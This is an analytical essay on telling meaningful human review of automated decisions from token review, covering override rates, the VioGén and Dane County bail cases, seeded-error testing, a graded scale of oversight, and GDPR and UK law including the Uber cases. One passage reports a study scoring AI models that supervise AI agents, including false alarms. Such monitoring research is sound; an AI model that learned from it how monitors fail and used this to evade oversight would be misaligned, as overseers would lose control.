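Suppose two benefits offices each override their software in 20 of every 1,000 cases, an agreement rate of 98 percent. The first handles routine renewals, and its officers would have decided only 40 cases differently on their own. They overrode the software in 20 of these and followed it in 20, so their reliance is 50 percent. The second handles complicated disability claims, and its officers would have decided 200 differently. They followed the software in 180 of them, so their reliance is 90 percent. That reliance may be justified if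 the software decides such claims better than they do. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) deals with this by calculating separately how often people accept correct and incorrect advice they had disagreed with.

The override rate and the error rate must also describe the same cases, because the error rate depends on how an organisation selects cases for review. Suppose the software sends an officer the 100 cases in which its confidence is lowest, ten of which are wrong, and the officer overrides two. The officer's agreement rate is 98 percent, the same as the careful reviewer's, but at least eight of the ten errors go uncorrected. If the officer had received 100 cases at random, only about two would have been wrong, and two overrides might have corrected them all.

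Reviewers also choose which cases to scrutinise. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes someone who knows that an AI's positive recommendations are very unlikely to be wrong, so they accept all of those and scrutinise only the negative ones. Such a reviewer might have a very high agreement rate for a good reason. The hiring managers the ICO described also concentrated on one kind of output, but an applicant's low score is no reason to assume that the software scored them correctly. An organisation should at least report separate agreement rates for approvals and refusals.

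Reviewers can also affect outcomes before the software produces any output. Suppose caseworkers notice that the software miscounts a certain kind of income, and the developers correct the fault. If the error rate falls from 2 to 0.5 percent, a perfect reviewer's agreement rate will rise from 98 to 99.5 percent. Agreement will also be high if the reviewers helped to write the software's rules, although the software may then repeat their mistakes. An organisation can document this influence by recording which changes reviewers asked for and which it made. But this record does not show that anyone considered a particular claimant's case.

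Some reviewers enter the data that the software uses. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Staff interviewed each person and entered the answers. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), many staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others saw the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the profile to suit what the person wanted. A single national agreement rate would not have shown these differences.

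### The 95 percent figure for Spanish police

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she has reported him. In the version introduced in 2019, an officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. A formula then gives the case one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers may raise the level but not lower it.

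AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study that found officers kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. Officials gave about the same figure a decade later in a New York Times article, which The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

Eticas, which audits algorithms, takes the figure as evidence that officers do not really decide. Its report, *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), concludes that officers "are delegating their agency onto the system". Its summary of the audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, states that the decision "is being left to an algorithm".

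That may be true, but 95 percent agreement does not show it. Since officers cannot lower a level, a case counts as agreement even when the officer thinks the level is too high. An officer worried about a woman may also mark a doubtful indicator as present, which can raise the level without an override. And although the audit once refers to 95 percent of officers, the figure is a share of cases. It would be the same if every officer raised one level in 20, or if one officer in 20 raised every level and the rest raised none.

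Calculating the minimum share of errors that officers missed requires knowing how often VioGén rated the risk too low, which the figures on later violence do not show. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8 percent of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14 percent of those at low risk, reported being harmed again. In 2021 these two levels made up 45 and 42 percent of active cases. Together, the figures suggest that in about 9.5 percent of all cases, a woman was rated at negligible or low risk and then harmed again. If all of those ratings were errors, an override rate of 5 percent would mean that officers missed at least 47 percent of the errors.

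A low-risk rating still implies some risk, and 14 percent may be roughly what "low" should mean. The ratings also affect later violence, because they determine how much protection women get. For judging the officers, a rating is an error if it was too low given what the police knew or could have found out at the time.

A 2017 study by VioGén's own team measured how well the scores separated women who were attacked again from women who were not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. VioGén scored between 0.658 and 0.8. Near-perfect predictions therefore cannot explain why officers agreed with VioGén 95 percent of the time, although the officers may not have had the information to make better predictions.

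Sometimes more information was available. In February 2018 a psychologist named Itziar P. went to the police in Castellón to report her husband's threats. She had recordings of him, including one in which he said he would take away what she loved most. The police report rated the risk as low, and seven months later he killed their two daughters. At the time, VioGén's forms did not properly cover danger to children, the sort of gap a reviewer is supposed to fill. This case shows that review failed to catch a terrible mistake, but not how often officers missed signs of danger.

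To test whether officers catch VioGén's errors, specialists in domestic violence could reassess a random sample of cases from the full evidence, without seeing the system's rating. If the specialists judged the rating too low in 20 percent of cases, officers who raised it in 5 percent would have missed at least three quarters of these errors. If the specialists judged it too low in only 4 percent, the officers might have caught every error. Records of changes to the forms would show whether officers altered their answers after seeing the rating, and figures for each officer would show whether a few people made most of the overrides.

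Data on how agreement varied with workload would also help. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload. If the cases had not changed, this would be better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 95 percent figure. However, The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, so any new study would be of a different system.

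### Frequent disagreement in a Wisconsin bail court

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, conversely, take low agreement as a sign that judges do not rely on algorithms too much. They cite evidence from Virginia that an algorithm's influence declined over time, as well as high override rates in studies of American courts, including the previously mentioned field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

The software there recommended either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which does not. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared these with the cases in which the judge did not see it. The agreement rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

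| | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond recommended | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail recommended | 43.3% | 51.6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 percent as the agreement rate for judges who saw the recommendations, but that is the rate for cases in which judges did not see them. Judges who did not see the recommendation decided differently from it in 30.1 percent of cases, and seeing it reduced this by 5.6 percentage points. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without any advice. On balance, the software changed the outcome in fewer than one in five of the cases in which the judge would otherwise have disagreed.

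Judges in this court rejected almost half of the cash bail recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping them. This supports Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's view, at least for this court. But frequent disagreement does not show that judges were using the recommendations well. Seeing the recommendations did not change the rate of wrong decisions, which could mean that judges largely ignored them or that good and bad changes cancelled out.

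It would help to know the judges' reasons for their overrides and what happened afterwards. In 162 cases, judges saw a recommendation of cash bail but chose a signature bond, and court records can show whether the defendants returned to court or committed new crimes. In another 70 cases, judges imposed cash bail against the recommendation. Nobody can observe how those defendants would have behaved with a signature bond, so it is harder to tell which of these overrides were mistakes.

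The trial also suggests that the Spanish figure lacks a baseline, which is how often officers would have chosen the same level as VioGén without seeing its result. If that baseline is 93 percent, the software changed few of their decisions, but if it is only 60 percent, the software changed many.

### Why a target for overrides backfires

A very low override rate can be a warning sign. A checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2026), gives override frequency and the error detection rate as examples of performance indicators for human oversight, and ICO's *Human review* suggests keeping a log of overrides. These records are useful because an unexpected change in the rate is a reason to investigate. Setting a minimum override rate causes problems, however, because reviewers then have to reach a particular number.

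Suppose each reviewer must override at least 5 percent of outputs, and the software is wrong in 2 percent. In 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches all 20 errors must still override 30 correct decisions to meet the quota of 50. The organisation ends up with 30 wrong decisions, compared with 20 without a reviewer.

Setting the target at 2 percent, to match the error rate, would not solve the problem, because a reviewer who overrides decisions at random would meet it. Errors are also unevenly spread. A reviewer with 100 cases a month will receive two errors on average, but none in about 13 percent of months and three or more in about a third. Someone who has to make two overrides a month must sometimes override correct decisions, and has little incentive to look for a third error.

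Reviewers who are short of their override target will probably choose the overrides that cause them the least trouble. A benefits officer might take a few pounds off several payments, expecting nobody to appeal over so little. The override log would then look healthier, but the organisation could learn less from it about whether anyone was checking the difficult cases. A limit on overrides, such as NaviHealth's 1 percent target for nursing home stays, has the opposite fault of discouraging justified overrides.

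Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that expecting people to override algorithms regularly gives false comfort, because they tend to do so in harmful ways. The evidence is more mixed, since some judges do better than the algorithms they override. But a target for overrides applies to all reviewers, whether or not their judgement is good. Wagner's suggestion that reviewers should use their authority regularly has the same weakness if an organisation turns it into a rule.

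The error detection rate is a better indicator, because a reviewer cannot raise it much by overriding a few cases at random. But the organisation can calculate it only from cases in which it already knows the right answer. The EDPS checklist also recommends finding the root causes of failures. Reviewers who help with this will have fewer errors left to override, so an override target would penalise them for getting the software fixed.

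## Measuring how much a reviewer changes decisions

Measuring a reviewer's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and an agreement rate records only what happened. Three such comparisons are possible, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same decision. Suppose software recommends refusing an application for housing aid, the refusal is correct, and an officer signs it.

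1. Would any decision have gone out without the officer? No, if every letter needs a signature.
2. Would this decision have been different if the software's recommendation had simply taken effect? No, because the software had already reached the same answer.
3. Would the officer have changed the decision if the software had been wrong? The signed letter does not show this.

The answer to the first question is the same for every letter because it depends on the officer's position in the process. The answer to the second varies by case. Baum and Laux point out that even a reviewer whose approval is not required becomes necessary to a particular outcome by overriding the machine. The answer to the third depends on how the officer works. An officer who read the file and one who signed it unread leave identical records, but only the one who read it would have stopped a mistaken refusal. Similarly,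 a silent smoke alarm may be working or may have a flat battery, and the owner has to test it to find out.

The third question matters most when the software is good. If the software is right in 99 of 100 cases, even a perfect reviewer leaves 99 decisions unchanged. With respect to errors, review gives those 99 applicants only protection against a mistake that did not occur. But a reviewer who overrode every decision would also catch every mistake, so an organisation has to measure the false override rate (f) as well as the catch rate (c).

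Asking reviewers what they would have decided without AI is unreliable. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overestimate how accurate they would have been on their own, and to feel sure afterwards that they would not have made the AI's mistake. They cite a malpractice suit over a cancer that a radiologist missed. Defence witnesses argued that the cancer was visible only to someone who already knew where it was, but the plaintiff won more than $800,000.

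Five kinds of test give better evidence.

| Test | What the organisation compares | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | The reviewer's decisions with the known answers | Catch rate |
| Altered output | Decisions on the same case after a right and a wrong output | Catch rate and false override rate |
| Withheld output | Decisions made with and without the machine's output | The machine's effect on the reviewer |
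| Blind second review | Final decisions with those of a person who has not seen them or the output | Errors that got through and correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled |
| Machine alone | Final decisions with the machine's recorded outputs | The reviewer's effect on the outcome |

### Seeded errors and altered outputs

The share of seeded errors that a reviewer overrides estimates the catch rate, but only for the kinds of error in the test. Suppose 80 percent of a system's real errors are wrong incomes and 20 percent are mistaken identities. An officer who catches 90 percent of the wrong incomes and 10 percent of the mistaken identities has a true catch rate of 74 percent. A test that used only wrong incomes would give an estimate of 90 percent, and a test with equal numbers of each would give 50 percent. The organisation needs to match the real mix of errors in its test or report each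 kind separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends including matched cases without errors and changing the test cases regularly so that nobody learns to recognise them.

A benefits officer can open every document, feel thorough and still miss a mistake. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants did six programming tasks with an AI agent while a device tracked their eyes. Two tasks had no defect, two had a silent defect and two had a blatant one. The researchers recorded how thorough and confident participants felt, how they looked for further evidence, and whether they found and fixed the defect. Only the last of these measures a catch rate.

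In an altered-output test, reviewers get the same case with different outputs from the automated system. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, first establishes the right answer independently, then introduces a single known change. To test benefits officers, an organisation could take old claims that it should have granted and randomly show each officer either "grant" or "refuse" as the system's output.

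Suppose officers grant 95 percent of these claims after seeing "grant" and 60 percent after seeing "refuse". The false override rate is then 5 percent and the catch rate 60 percent. The difference between the two grant rates, 35 percentage points, is the output's influence on the decision. It would be 100 points if officers always followed the output and zero if they ignored it.

*Known Good, Known Bad* also compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to audit. This comparison would help an organisation learn why its officers miss errors. If they catch 30 percent in ordinary work and 80 percent when told to look for mistakes, they have the skill and information but are not using them. If they catch 30 percent either way, more vigilance is unlikely to help.

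Altering only the output can make the test too easy. When software refuses a claim because of another person's criminal record, that record is usually in the file, so the file supports the wrong answer. If a test changes "grant" to "refuse" but leaves the file intact, the officer can notice that the two contradict each other. A realistic test would alter the file as well.

### Withholding the output and reviewing blind

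An organisation can measure the machine's influence on live cases by hiding its output in a randomly chosen half of them. The resulting difference between averages can be much smaller than the share of individual cases the machine changed. In an invented example from Lehner and Yeo, AI raises a clinic's accuracy from 76.5 to 80 percent by changing 19.5 percent of diagnoses, 11.5 percent for the better and 8 percent for the worse. A randomised comparison would show the gain of 3.5 points but not how many diagnoses changed in each direction.

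Reviewers may also learn from the cases in which they see the output. If judges notice that a tool gives heavy weight to a missed court date, they may do the same without the tool. The two groups of decisions then become more alike, and the test underestimates the tool's influence.

A blind second review covers approvals as well as overrides, so it can find errors that the first reviewer let through. But the second reviewer also makes mistakes. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts assessed the results of 280 runs of an AI-assisted research process without knowing how each run had been set up. Their agreement averaged 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

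When errors are rare, even a little disagreement between reviewers can badly distort the estimated catch rate. Suppose software makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and the first reviewer corrects 15 of them and changes no correct outputs. A second reviewer, who is wrong in 5 percent of cases, identifies 19 of the 20 errors but also rejects 49 correct outputs. That makes 68 apparent errors, of which the first reviewer overrode about 14. The first reviewer's catch rate is 75 percent, but comparing the two reviewers' decisions gives 21 percent. A third person therefore has to settle the disagreements before anyone calculates the rate.

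### Comparing the final decision with the machine's alone

An organisation that stores every machine output can see which decisions its reviewers changed, as long as the machine would have produced the same outputs without the reviewers. To find out whether the changes helped, it needs to know what would have happened without them.

When software does the work, researchers can sometimes replay it to measure a reviewer's effect. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this with AI agents, measuring how much damage a supervisor's interventions prevent, minus any harm from false alarms. The supervisors were AI models, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored a net 29.1 points over 87 runs. Another, GPT-6 Luna, raised false alarms in 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded without intervention, but these did little harm because the agent usually still finished its task. Nobody can replay a case from a court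 or a benefits office, where a mistaken intervention can take away someone's freedom or income.

### The Dane County trial

The Dane County bail trial shows how much researchers can learn without replaying cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first field experiment to give a judge an algorithm's advice in randomly chosen cases. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and committing a new crime from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A formula combines these results with local policy to recommend cash bail or a signature bond. The commissioners who decided the cases could ignore the recommendation.

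*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results of a trial that made the tool's output available in a random half of hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The prosecution and defence lawyers saw the output too, so the trial measures the tool's effect on the whole hearing. For instance, a prosecutor might have asked for bail because of a high score.

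Decisions moved modestly toward the tool's recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45 percent received a signature bond when the tool was available, compared with 58 percent when it was not. But the share of cases with a new crime was almost the same, at 28 percent with the tool and 27 percent without it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

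Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. First, the tool did not separate risks well, since people with high risk scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Second, bail seems to have had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of those arrested would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

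### Outcomes that nobody observed

Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from the trial, covering 1,891 first arrests, to test whether the tool made decisions more accurate. They count a signature bond as a mistake if the person then commits a new crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have committed one on a signature bond. Court records show the first kind of mistake but not the second, which depends on what the person would have done under a different decision.

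Their solution relies on randomisation. The cases with and without the tool are alike on average, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond is the same in both groups. All of these people either got a signature bond, which was harmless, or got cash bail, which was unnecessary:

harmless signature bonds + unnecessary cash bail = people who would not offend on a signature bond

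The total is unknown but equal in the two groups, so a group with fewer harmless signature bonds must have more unnecessary cash bail by the same amount. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 cases in each group.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 550 | 540 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Harmless signature bonds fall by 10, so unnecessary cash bail must rise by 10. Signature bonds followed by a new crime also fall by 10, so the total number of mistakes stays the same. The calculation gives the change in mistakes but not the number in either group. It assumes that the tool affects people's behaviour only through the bail decision. This would be false if, for example, a judge's remarks about a high score frightened someone into behaving.

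In the real data, the tool did not significantly change either kind of mistake, overall or for white people, non-white people, men and women separately.

### Judge and tool compared with the tool alone

Withholding the tool measures only the tool's effect on the judges. Measuring the judges' effect on outcomes requires comparing their decisions with what the tool would have decided alone. Judges who saw the recommendation departed from it in about a quarter of cases, so they had a large effect on the decisions people received, even though seeing it changed few of the judges' decisions.

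It is harder to establish whether that effect was good, because the trial had no group in which the tool decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still work out what the tool would have decided in every case. Replacing the judge would change nothing in cases where the tool's recommendation matched the judge's decision. Where the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the records show how the person behaved.

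The remaining cases are those in which the judge imposed cash bail when the tool advised a signature bond. They made up 9.4 percent of the cases decided without seeing that advice. The true difference between judge and tool lies between the result if all these people would have offended on a signature bond and the result if none would have. Combining both halves of the trial narrows this range.

The tool alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did, whether or not the judges saw its advice. For missed risks, the difference was generally not significant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, that the tool alone would have made more errors than the judges, is therefore too simple. Compared with judges who did not see its advice, the tool would have had a significantly higher overall error rate for violent crime. For new crime of any kind, its overall error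 rate would have been significantly higher among non-white people, but not across the whole population studied.

Whether judges without the tool decide better than the tool alone depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is. When the outcome is any new crime, the judges do better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed risk. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data do not show which is better, and the tool alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

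The researchers also tried Llama 3, an open-source language model, in place of the tool, and it too was harsher than the judges. That model is now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the method would work for any system that can produce a recommendation from the same records.

This analysis measures how well judges and algorithms classify people, not how much crime they prevent. It counts cash bail as correct for someone who would offend whatever the judge did, even though bail prevents nothing in that case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* instead divides people into those who would offend only if released, those who would offend regardless and those who would not offend at all. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this because it requires stronger assumptions. The distinction matters because if bail keeps only 5 percent of people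 from offending, even perfect predictions could prevent few crimes. But the judges were more lenient than the tool, which could still have spared many people from having to find money or stay in jail.

### A graded scale

These measures make it possible to grade review instead of simply calling it nominal or substantive.

| Level | What the reviewer achieves | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overrides do not change what happens | A test override fails to stop or alter the decision |
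| 1 | Overrides take effect, but the reviewer overrides right outputs as often as wrong ones | c and f are about equal |
| 2 | The reviewer overrides wrong outputs more often than right ones, but does more harm than good | c is clearly above f, but overrides do not break even |
| 3 | Overrides do more good than harm | Blind review or later outcomes show a net benefit |
| 4 | The benefit holds for every main kind of error and group of people, at normal workloads and over time | Repeated tests with separate results for each |

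Oversight is nominal at levels 0 and 1 and substantive from level 2 upwards. An officer who signs every letter without reading it is at level 1, as is someone who overrides decisions at random. The radiologists in the knee study that Campagner and colleagues analysed were at level 2, because they caught two-thirds of the AI's errors but changed a larger number of its correct answers to wrong ones.

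The same person can be at different levels for different cases. The hiring manager in the earlier example was at level 3 for the applicants the software recommended and at level 1 for the rejections she approved unread. An organisation should therefore grade each kind of decision separately.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to calculate the person's causal share in a result. The model assumes that the abilities of the person and the machine are fully known and do not change. The causal share also does not measure quality, because even someone who overrides the machine at random has a causal share.

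### Indicators in the 2026 frameworks

Several frameworks published in 2026 list indicators of effective oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), for example, recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental workload and how well the system recovers. The table compares some of these indicators with the scale.

| Indicator | Framework | What it can show |
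|---|---|---|
| Whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes | Kasneci and Kasneci | Whether review is above level 0 |
| Review time compared with the time available | *Builder, Defender, Breaker* | Whether reviewers are too rushed to check, but not whether they check |
| Rejection and correction rates | *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* | How often reviewers intervene, but not whether they are right |
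| Catch rate on seeded errors over time | *Builder, Defender, Breaker* | Level 2, if the false override rate is much lower |
| Quality of overrides | Kasneci and Kasneci | Level 3, if the benefit of the right overrides outweighs the harm of the wrong ones |
| Detection and quality of interventions | *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* | Levels 2 and 3 |

Many of the indicators concern conditions for good review, such as time, training and complete records. These indicators are easy to collect and good at exposing failure, since a reviewer with 20 seconds for a 12-minute check cannot be completing it. But a reviewer with plenty of time may still sign without reading.

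The quality of overrides is an especially useful measure because an organisation can find out whether review corrects at least as many errors as it introduces by rechecking only the overrides, which are usually a small share of cases. But the organisation cannot learn from them how many errors the reviewer missed.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures. An auditor who reads the files for ten missed errors may notice that all ten lacked the same document. *LAAF* reports that most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have taken place under simulated conditions, so there is little evidence on how well oversight works outside the laboratory, and the Dane County trial is unusual.

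### Ethical limits, small samples and wider effects

Seeded errors and altered outputs deceive reviewers, so staff should know that such tests take place, but not which cases are tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a test that changes a live system becomes an incident, so it is safer to use old cases. If a blind review of old cases finds a wrongful refusal, the organisation has to correct it as well as count it.

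Withholding an unproven tool from half of all defendants is easier to justify than withholding human review from half of them, particularly where people have a right to review. This is one reason to calculate what the machine alone would have decided instead of letting it decide. Trials are also best run before everyone depends on the tool. According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Dane County planned to supply the tool in every eligible custody case from 3 January 2020, which left no group without it for comparison. The final report, which found no benefit, came four years later.

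Small organisations will struggle to get precise results. An officer who catches 16 of 20 seeded errors has a measured catch rate of 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. Narrowing this to about five points either way would take about 250 seeded errors, or one every working day for a year. A randomised trial would need about 6,700 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the final error rate from 5 to 4 percent. Combining the results of several officers makes the estimate more precise, but can hide an officer who approves everything.

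All of these tests take the software, the rules and the applications as given, so they miss any effect that review has on them. A manager may avoid setting an unreasonable cut-off score because caseworkers would notice and complain. Applicants may be less likely to lie if they expect a person to read their answers. Such effects can also be harmful, for instance if developers test their software less carefully because they expect reviewers to catch its faults.

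An organisation could look for effects of review on applicants, managers and developers by introducing it in some offices before others, in random order, and comparing the quality of applications, the machine's error rate and the final decisions. This comparison would not reveal any effect on developers if every office used the same software. With only a dozen offices, it could easily miss a real effect on managers or applicants.

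## How the law tells real review from token review

Courts and regulators seldom have data on how often reviewers catch errors, so they usually have to work out from documents and testimony whether a person took a real part in a decision. This matters because several legal protections against automated decisions no longer apply once a person is sufficiently involved.

### Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to solely automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously. Refusing someone a loan or ending their contract would usually qualify. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention,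 give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

Article 22 does not apply if a reviewer takes a real part before the decision is made. If a reviewer only hears appeals afterwards, the original decision is still solely automated, and the appeal is one of the safeguards the organisation owes the person.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in February 2018, a decision can still count as "solely" automated even if a person has handled the file. An organisation cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement, and someone who routinely applies automatic profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

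The guidelines also describe review that does count, in which a person reviews what is in effect a recommendation from software and considers other factors before making the final decision (quoted in Zwenne, 2022). They tell organisations to record the degree of human involvement but do not specify how much influence is enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The word "solely" would stay, so courts would still have to identify token review. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it takes effect.

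### When a score is the decision

A bank officer may have full authority over a loan and still rely almost entirely on a figure from another company's software. The EU's Court of Justice considered this situation in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its methods but withheld the weight it gave each factor, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

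The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could have asked the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain. The same reasoning could apply to a housing authority in Europe that refused almost everyone a background-check company flagged. The company's flag might then be the decision, even though an officer at the authority signed each refusal.

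The ruling does not specify how strong the reliance on the score has to be. The share of low-scoring applicants who are refused is a poor measure of that reliance, because the bank's staff might have refused most of them anyway after reading their bank statements. The ruling does not require the bank to check whether staff would have done so.

### Four drivers and a team in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to judge the human review at Uber, which had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, reports Uber's defence that the software only detected possible fraud and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber also said its internal rules required the team to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's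 information.

As Uber described it, this arrangement fits the regulators' guidelines well, because the reviewers had the power to decide and were supposed to look beyond the output. The district court accepted Uber's account in 2021 without testing whether it was true. As the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021) explains, Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested this one.

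On 4 April 2023 the appeal court reached the opposite conclusion about three of the drivers. According to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*, Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case manually, but it did not show that this was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to these drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, describes the judgment as a rejection of Uber's attempt to rely on "humans in the loop".

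The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed it. The court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible enough.

The court found only that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków team did more than approve everything unread. This puts the burden of proof on the right party, since Uber had the team's records and the drivers could not see what happened in the team's office. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers now has a good reason to keep evidence of what they do.

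However, the evidence that the court found missing would have shown that the team influenced decisions, not that it made them accurately. A team that cleared drivers at random would also have had examples and figures to offer. The interview is limited evidence too, because an interviewer can listen politely and then confirm the software's suspicion. But it gave the fourth driver a chance to supply facts that the software lacked, and the other three never had that chance.

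In October 2023, a court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the judgment and imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions.

### The fine of August 2026

After the Amsterdam judgment, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. The AP found that there had been no review at all, rather than token review.

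Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator CNIL, which worked with the Dutch DPA on the case, is more explicit in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026), which refers to the "complete absence of human intervention".

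The AP's finding covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Amsterdam judgment concerned permanent deactivations for fraud, so the AP was not ruling on the same decisions. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. The AP's case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and came to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

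Uber disputes part of the finding. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year of a case that spans several, and it excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. In a statement in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said it had discontinued the policies years ago and that its process now includes human reviews. The AP agrees that the violations have stopped.

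Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 the EDPB reported no final court decision. The disagreement about permanent deactivations could matter on appeal, because if Uber can show that a person handled them, the court may have to decide whether that person's role was more than symbolic. If the AP's finding stands, the case will confirm that such decisions need human involvement but will not settle how much is enough.

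The fine is still large enough to give companies a reason to care about the question. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that it is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the maximum is 4 percent. Rijo also quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, who said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." A glance would meet that requirement, so companies that already have reviewers will learn more from the AP's guidance.

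In March 2025, the AP consulted on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. Under the draft, a reviewer must have real authority to overrule the software and must not rubber-stamp its decisions. The AP also recognised that reviewers may fail because they have too little time or because the system is unclear. This improves on the 2018 EU guidelines, which do not list time among the reviewer's needs. An inspector taking this approach to the Kraków team would ask how many cases each member handled in a day, as well as what the internal rules were.

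### The UK's statutory test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes scoring people by software. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

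The Act also made it easier to automate decisions lawfully. Organisations can generally leave a decision to software unless it uses sensitive data, such as health records. When they do, they must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, and offer them human intervention and a way to contest the result.

The ICO considers human involvement meaningful if a person can exercise real influence before the decision applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Applying the system's output without properly considering whether it is appropriate does not count. Helping to design the scoring model does not count either, because that work is done long before the software scores any particular applicant.

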